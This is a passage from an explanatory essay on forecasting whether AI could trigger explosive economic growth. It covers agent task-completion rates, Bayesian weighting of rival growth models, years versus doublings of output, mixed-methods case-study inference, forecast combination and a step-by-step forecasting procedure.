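| 34% | 0.03% |
| 17% | 2.5% |
| 8.4% | 17% |
| 4.2% | 42% |
| 2.1% | 65% |
| 1.05% | 81% |

The failure rate falls steadily, yet the share of completed projects stays near zero, rises sharply and then levels off. These results match the actual scores of 2.5% and about 42%, but real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, and real projects don't all have 20 steps. The match therefore shows only that the jump could have happened without a sudden breakthrough. Epoch AI similarly shows that a steady rise on its capability index produces an S-shaped rise on each benchmark, and that on some benchmarks a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

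Even at 41.3%, most projects fall short. A client who has to inspect every result to find the good ones saves much less than 41% of the cost. Freelance projects also have a written brief and a final deliverable, while many jobs have neither. Erdil points out that booking flights and hotels is only a small part of a travel agent's job, and Jones makes the same point about radiologists.

Forecasters could have had more warning of the jump if they had known how close the failed projects came to success. A project ruined by one bad file and a project in which the agent understood nothing both count as failures, but if most of an agent's failures are of the first kind, one of the next two models will probably succeed.

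## How to combine the two kinds of evidence

Nobody has a set of scored forecasts showing how much weight trends and case studies deserve when predicting a new growth regime. A forecaster can still combine them by treating both as evidence about rival models of growth. Three models cover most of the dispute: constant growth at roughly today's rate, phase changes, and a smooth superexponential curve. The forecaster weighs each piece of evidence, whether a table of world output or a mill owner's account book, by how probable it would be if each model were true.

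### Priors, likelihoods and flexibility

The forecaster starts by giving each model a weight, called its prior, which is the probability that the model is right before considering the evidence. Bayes' rule then updates the weights:

new weight = prior × probability of the evidence under the model ÷ total

The total is this product summed over all the models, so the new weights add up to 100%. Only the ratios between the probabilities matter. Evidence can therefore support a model under which it was unlikely, as long as it was even less likely under the others.

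A good fit is weaker evidence for a model with many adjustable constants. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argued that Hanson's model of three exponentials can't be judged only by how well its best version fits. Even if the model as a whole starts with the same probability as a simpler one, that probability is divided among all its versions, so each version starts with less.

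Suppose someone divides 10,000 years into 20 periods of 500 years and believes that growth jumped in two of them, but doesn't know which two. There are 190 possible pairs, so each gets 1/190 of this phase-change model's weight. If only one pair matches the record, that pair has to make the record 190 times as probable as the smooth-curve model does for the two models to do equally well. The smooth-curve model also has constants to fit, though fewer. If not knowing their values in advance lowers the probability that model gives the record by a factor of 10, the matching pair only has to make the record 19 times as probable as the best-fitting smooth curve does.

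Another commenter found the simplicity argument only mildly compelling, because knowledge of similar systems should easily outweigh it. The same example shows how such knowledge could do so. If archaeological finds and factory records narrow each jump to two possible periods, only four pairs of periods remain, and the handicap falls from 190 to 4. But this works only if the dates come from evidence other than the growth record, and Christiano suspected that belief in separate revolutions was mostly folklore.

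The two sides also disagreed about what similar systems look like. The commenter thought most industries grow fast, level off and often decline. The other side replied that productivity in semiconductors, farming and batteries has improved fairly continuously for decades. Someone cited the cost records compiled by Nagy, Farmer and Lafond in support, but the commenter thought many of the graphs were S-shaped. Anton Howes, an economic historian, explained how both could be right. The gains from tractors run out once every farm has one, but total productivity can still grow exponentially if new inventions arrive quickly enough.

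We therefore can't infer the shape of total growth from the shape of growth in single industries. Garfinkel made a more relevant comparison, with other quantities whose growth rate had recently risen a lot. A hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits such data, but he suspects that extending it usually gives bad predictions. World population and the size of Royal Navy warships both grew roughly hyperbolically for a time, then stopped doing so. These two examples support his suspicion but are too few to establish a base rate.

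His preferred alternative is hard to evaluate. He thinks growth before industrialization was more likely erratic, beneath some rough ceiling, than cleanly exponential. Until someone specifies how erratic it was and where the ceiling lay, nobody can calculate how probable the historical record is under this model. Almost any record would be compatible with it, so it deserves little credit for fitting the actual one.

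### Years or doublings

Growth might accelerate once every so many years or once every so many doublings of output. The forecaster's choice between these assumptions determines which part of history matters most, as Roodman's output series shows.

| Period | Years | Doublings of output | Share of years | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1500 | 11,500 | 7.4 | 96% | 48% |
| 1500–1950 | 450 | 4.3 | 4% | 28% |
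| 1950–2019 | 69 | 3.8 | 0.6% | 24% |

A forecaster who weights data by the number of years it covers relies almost entirely on the ancient millennia, where the figures are least reliable. Garfinkel had this problem when he weighted his regression on premodern population by the length of each interval. The exponent became significantly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of a single observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that observation, the exponent was not significantly above zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

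Christiano counts doublings of output, which gives more weight to the acceleration after 1500 but also to the recent lack of acceleration. Output has doubled almost four times since 1950. Under Roodman's exponent, growth should have become about four times as fast over that period, but it slowed. Christiano accepts that this stagnation is some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration and should raise the probability of more stagnation.

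The unit can even reverse the meaning of a piece of evidence. In Roodman's hindcast from 1700, a surge as large as the actual one by 1820 had about a 5% chance under the smooth curve. For the phase-change model, assume two jumps in 12,000 years, which is also two jumps in about 15 doublings. The years from 1700 to 1820 cover 0.9 of a doubling. Counting years, the chance of a jump in that period was 2%, so the surge is 2.5 times as probable under the smooth curve. Counting doublings, the chance was 12%, and the surge is 2.4 times as probable under phase changes. (Both figures ignore ordinary luck in the phase-change model and take the frequency of jumps from a history that includes this one.)

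The forecasts differ even more. Growth of 3% a year would bring 3.2 more doublings by 2100. At two jumps per 15 doublings, the chance of at least one more jump by then is 34%, compared with 1.2% when counting by years.

Doublings seem a better unit than years, because new technologies and institutions come from economic activity, and more of it now happens in a year than once happened in many centuries. But some changes, such as raising a generation with new skills, take calendar time however rich the world is. Someone who gives doublings 80% of the weight and years 20% gets a 27% chance of another jump by 2100.

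### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives constant growth a weight of 60%, phase changes 30% and the smooth superexponential curve 10%. The forecaster also thinks that the chance of explosive growth by some set date is 1% under constant growth, 15% under phase changes and 70% under the smooth curve. All these numbers are invented. The overall forecast is:

0.60 × 1% + 0.30 × 15% + 0.10 × 70% = 12.1%

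Now a historian finds evidence that is twice as likely under phase changes as under either other model. The weight on phase changes rises from 30% to 46%, equal to the weight on constant growth. This greatly strengthens the historical case for phase changes, but the forecast rises only to 12.8%. The table compares this with other possible changes.

| Change | Constant growth | Phase changes | Smooth curve | Forecast |
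|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 12.1% |
| Evidence twice as likely under phase changes | 46% | 46% | 8% | 12.8% |
| Evidence ten times as likely under phase changes | 16% | 81% | 3% | 14.2% |
| Evidence twice as likely under constant growth | 75% | 19% | 6% | 7.9% |
| Evidence twice as likely under the smooth curve | 55% | 27% | 18% | 17.4% |
| Chance of explosion under phase changes doubles to 30% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 16.6% |

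Evidence for phase changes has little effect on the forecast, because it takes weight from both of the other models and the effects nearly cancel. Complete proof that history consisted of phase changes would raise the chance of explosive growth only to 15%, while complete disproof would lower it only to the 10.9% that the other two models together imply.

A case study could do more by changing the 15% chance of another phase change. To do that, it would need to examine what limits growth today and whether AI is about to remove that limit. If it doubled the chance, the forecast would rise more than it would from proof that all earlier accelerations were phase changes. The forecast also depends heavily on the smooth curve, which supplies 7 of the 12.1 points with only a tenth of the weight. Moving half of that weight to constant growth would cut the forecast to 8.7%.

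With other numbers, the argument about history can matter a good deal. If phase changes implied a 60% chance of explosive growth by the date, the original forecast would be 25.6%, and the historian's evidence would raise it to 33.5%. A forecaster can do this calculation before deciding whether to spend months on the historical question.

### Where Garfinkel and Roodman ended up

The debate between Garfinkel and Roodman ended in much the same way. Garfinkel favours phase changes, yet still thinks another jump is more likely than not. He expects a hyperbolic curve to imply a higher probability, but wrote that people should be prepared for a jump whichever view of history they prefer.

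Roodman mostly sided with Christiano but found episodic acceleration quite plausible, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. He added that believing in episodes doesn't rule out an explosion. Christiano doubted that his noncommittal conclusion from history would change even if he changed his mind on every disputed point.

The estimates differ more than this suggests, because Garfinkel's has no deadline. If there is an even chance of another jump over the next thousand years, and the yearly chance is constant, the chance of one by 2100 is only 5%. Evidence that earlier jumps happened doesn't show how soon the next is likely to come, which someone planning for this century needs to know.

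### Joining case studies to statistics

In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) developed a formal way to learn from statistics and case studies together, and applied it to the origins of electoral systems and the causes of civil war. They classify each case by how the outcome depends on a possible cause. For coal and industrialization, this would give four types of region: those that industrialize only with cheap coal, only without it, either way, or not at all. Nobody can observe a region's type directly, so researchers estimate how common each type is.

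A small example from their later book, *Integrated Inferences*, shows how the evidence combines. In terms of coal, it works like this:

1. Take two regions. If all four types are equally likely, the chance that both are regions that industrialize only with coal is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.
2. Statistics show that both had cheap coal and both industrialized. Each region therefore either needed coal or would have industrialized anyway, and the chance that both needed it rises to 1/4.
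3. A historian searches both archives for a clue that is certain to be there if coal made the difference and has a 50% chance of being there otherwise. The clue turns up in both, so the chance becomes 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4/9.

If the clue had been missing from either archive, the chance that both regions needed coal would have dropped to zero.

With more cases, researchers might have basic figures for all of them but archival evidence for only a few. For any assumed mix of types, they calculate the probability of the data from the cases with only basic figures and the probability of the data from the cases that also have archival evidence, then multiply the two. The same calculation can update their view of how informative the archival evidence is.

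Detailed data on even a few cases can be very valuable. In one simulation in an online chapter, also called *Mixing methods*, data on 1,000 cases showed that a cause almost always produced its effect but didn't show which of two routes it took. Adding detailed data on only 20 cases raised the estimated share that took the true route from 50% to 98%. In another simulation, detailed data on 100 of 20,000 cases worked nearly as well as detailed data on all of them.

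How much we learn from observing an intermediate step depends on assumptions about how the cause arose. In a further simulation, 2,000 cases had data on the cause, an intermediate step and the outcome. When the researcher allowed for hidden factors that might influence all three, observing the intermediate step did not change the probability that the cause had produced the outcome, which stayed at 50%. When the researcher knew that the cause had been assigned at random, the probability was 86% if the step was present and 53% if it was absent.

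The evidence on world growth is close to the kind from which nothing can be learned. Coal was not randomly assigned, and later industrializers copied Britain, so they are not independent cases. Historians also concentrate on places that took off. *Integrated Inferences* warns that someone who records only cases where the outcome occurred, and doesn't account for that selection, will conclude that the cause makes no difference. The method is much better suited to comparing English counties, or firms that adopt AI, than to explaining two accelerations of the world economy.

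Two historians can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, if they started with different priors. Humphreys and Jacobs, in their *Supplementary Materials*, stress that failing a test does less damage to a hypothesis that was well supported beforehand. Suppose a clue appears 90% of the time if a hypothesis is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Its absence cuts a 50% prior to 11%, but a 95% prior only to 70%.

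If they write their probabilities down, others can at least see where they disagree and try different values. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* (Fairfield and Charman, 2025) takes a similar approach to re-examining qualitative research, with examples from climate politics. The dispute over spinners' wages would suit this approach too.

### Averaging forecasts

A simpler approach is to average the forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research on this and traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight at a 1906 competition was very close to the truth. Averaging works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel.

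In theory, more accurate forecasts should get more weight. If the errors are unbiased and independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the typical errors. The table shows an example with two growth forecasts whose typical errors are 2 and 3 percentage points.

| Weight on the more accurate forecast | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 69% (ideal) | 1.66 |
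| 50% | 1.80 |
| 31% (ideal weights the wrong way round) | 2.17 |

The ideal weights are only slightly better than equal ones, but getting them the wrong way round is worse than ignoring the weaker forecast, and forecasters with a short track record can easily make that mistake. This helps to explain the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that equal weights often do as well as or better than sophisticated ones. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier and colleagues, 2023) argues that the puzzle comes from the way people usually produce such combinations, which can leave tests too weak to detect real differences in accuracy, so equal weights may look better than they are.

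Equal weights are a sensible default for independent lines of evidence, but they are riskier for rival models of growth, whose forecasts are very far apart. An equal average of 1%, 15% and 70% is 28.7%, more than twice the 12.1% in the worked example. The result also depends on how many versions of each model the forecaster includes. Adding two more hyperbolic curves that also imply 70% would raise the equal average to 45% without any new information, so giving every published curve equal weight is not a sensible default.

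Wang and colleagues also report that combining forecasts helps when the underlying process may change suddenly, because some models adapt faster than others. That is a good reason to keep both a trend forecast and a causal forecast, even if one currently looks better.

### Counting evidence once

Forecasts based on the same information tend to have similar errors, so averaging them does little to improve accuracy. If the errors of the two growth forecasts above had a correlation of 0.9, an equally weighted average would have a typical error of 2.4 points, which is larger than that of the more accurate forecast alone.

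Double counting also distorts Bayesian updates. Suppose a forecaster gives a phase-change model a 50% chance of being right against a single rival, and a trend and a case study are each three times as likely under the phase-change model. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability rises to 90%. If the case study only repeats the evidence behind the trend, the ratio stays at 3 and the probability should be 75%.

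Overlap of this kind is common in the history of growth. Hanson's and Roodman's curves both depend on McEvedy and Jones's population atlas, so they are not two independent votes for acceleration. Case evidence can come from the same place. To argue that Europe's growth before 1700 had precedents, Garfinkel cited the atlas's estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, although he distrusted its figures as the basis for a trend. (He did warn that nobody really knows these numbers.)

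The two kinds of evidence can also overlap by describing the same events. Part of the surge in Roodman's world output data by 1820 is the British growth that historians describe in detail. A forecaster who has already given the smooth curve less weight because of the surge shouldn't lower it again just because historians call the period a revolution. Historians add new information when they find something the output total doesn't contain, such as the reason a factory owner bought a machine. For each new item, the forecaster should therefore estimate how probable it is under each model, given the evidence already counted.

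### When a small weight dominates

Roodman's model with random shocks implies an infinite expected value for future output, because some of its possible paths reach infinity. Averaging it with a conventional forecast still gives an infinite expected value, even if the model has a weight of one in a million. Roodman concluded that giving the model even a tiny weight should make extreme outcomes seem more likely, and called his own view of growth "black swan-style", after the term for rare events with enormous consequences.

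The same thing happens on a smaller scale with finite numbers. Suppose a conventional model expects output to triple, and an extreme model with a 1% weight expects it to grow 10,000-fold:

0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 103

About 97% of that average comes from the model the forecaster considers very unlikely. If physical limits stop output from growing more than 100-fold, the average falls to about 4. The average then depends mostly on the assumed limit and very little on historical evidence, so expected output is a poor summary of the forecast.

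Probabilities are more stable. Moving 1% of the weight to a model with a 70% chance of explosive growth raises the overall chance by less than one percentage point. Roodman is right that a small chance of an extreme outcome can justify preparing for it. Whether it does depends on the stakes, but high stakes are no reason to give the extreme model more weight.

### A procedure for forecasters

The following steps put these points in a workable order:

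1. Define the outcome and the date, such as world output growing by at least 30% in some year before 2060.
2. List the rival models, including "none of these", and estimate the chance of the outcome under each.
3. Give each model a starting weight, divide the weight of any flexible model among its versions, and decide whether to count years or doublings.
4. Trace each piece of evidence to its original source and remove copies.
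5. Estimate how probable each remaining piece is under every model, given what is already in the calculation. Include the dull evidence, such as regions that had coal and never took off.
6. Calculate the forecast, vary each input in turn, and do further research on the inputs that change the answer most.
7. Write down what could happen in the next few years that would change the weights, and by how much.

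Most of the judgment is in deciding how much weight to give the extended trend and how much to give the historical cases. Four conditions help with that decision.

| Condition | Favours the trend | Favours cases |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The forecast looks no further ahead than the record goes back | It looks further ahead, or past a likely change in conditions |
| Data quality | People measured the figures independently | Authors copied or interpolated many of the figures |
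| Stability of causes | The process behind the trend is still running | An old condition has gone or a new one has appeared |
| Comparable cases | There are few, or researchers chose them for their outcomes | There are many independent ones, including failures |

Forecasting the price of computing in five years meets nearly all the conditions for relying on a trend, so the trend could reasonably get 90% of the weight. Case evidence is more useful for forecasting how quickly hospitals will adopt AI, because there are thousands of hospitals to compare and the record of adoption is short.

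World output in 2060 is harder to forecast. The record is long enough, but many of the early figures are copies or guesses, higher output no longer leads to faster population growth, and AI may be about to replace labour. We also have only two earlier accelerations to compare. A weight of 10–20% on the long-run superexponential curve seems reasonable, with the rest spread over constant growth and phase changes. Forecasters should estimate the chance of a phase change by 2060 mainly from current evidence on which tasks still need people, how fast the number of those tasks is shrinking, and how much of the world's spending goes on them.
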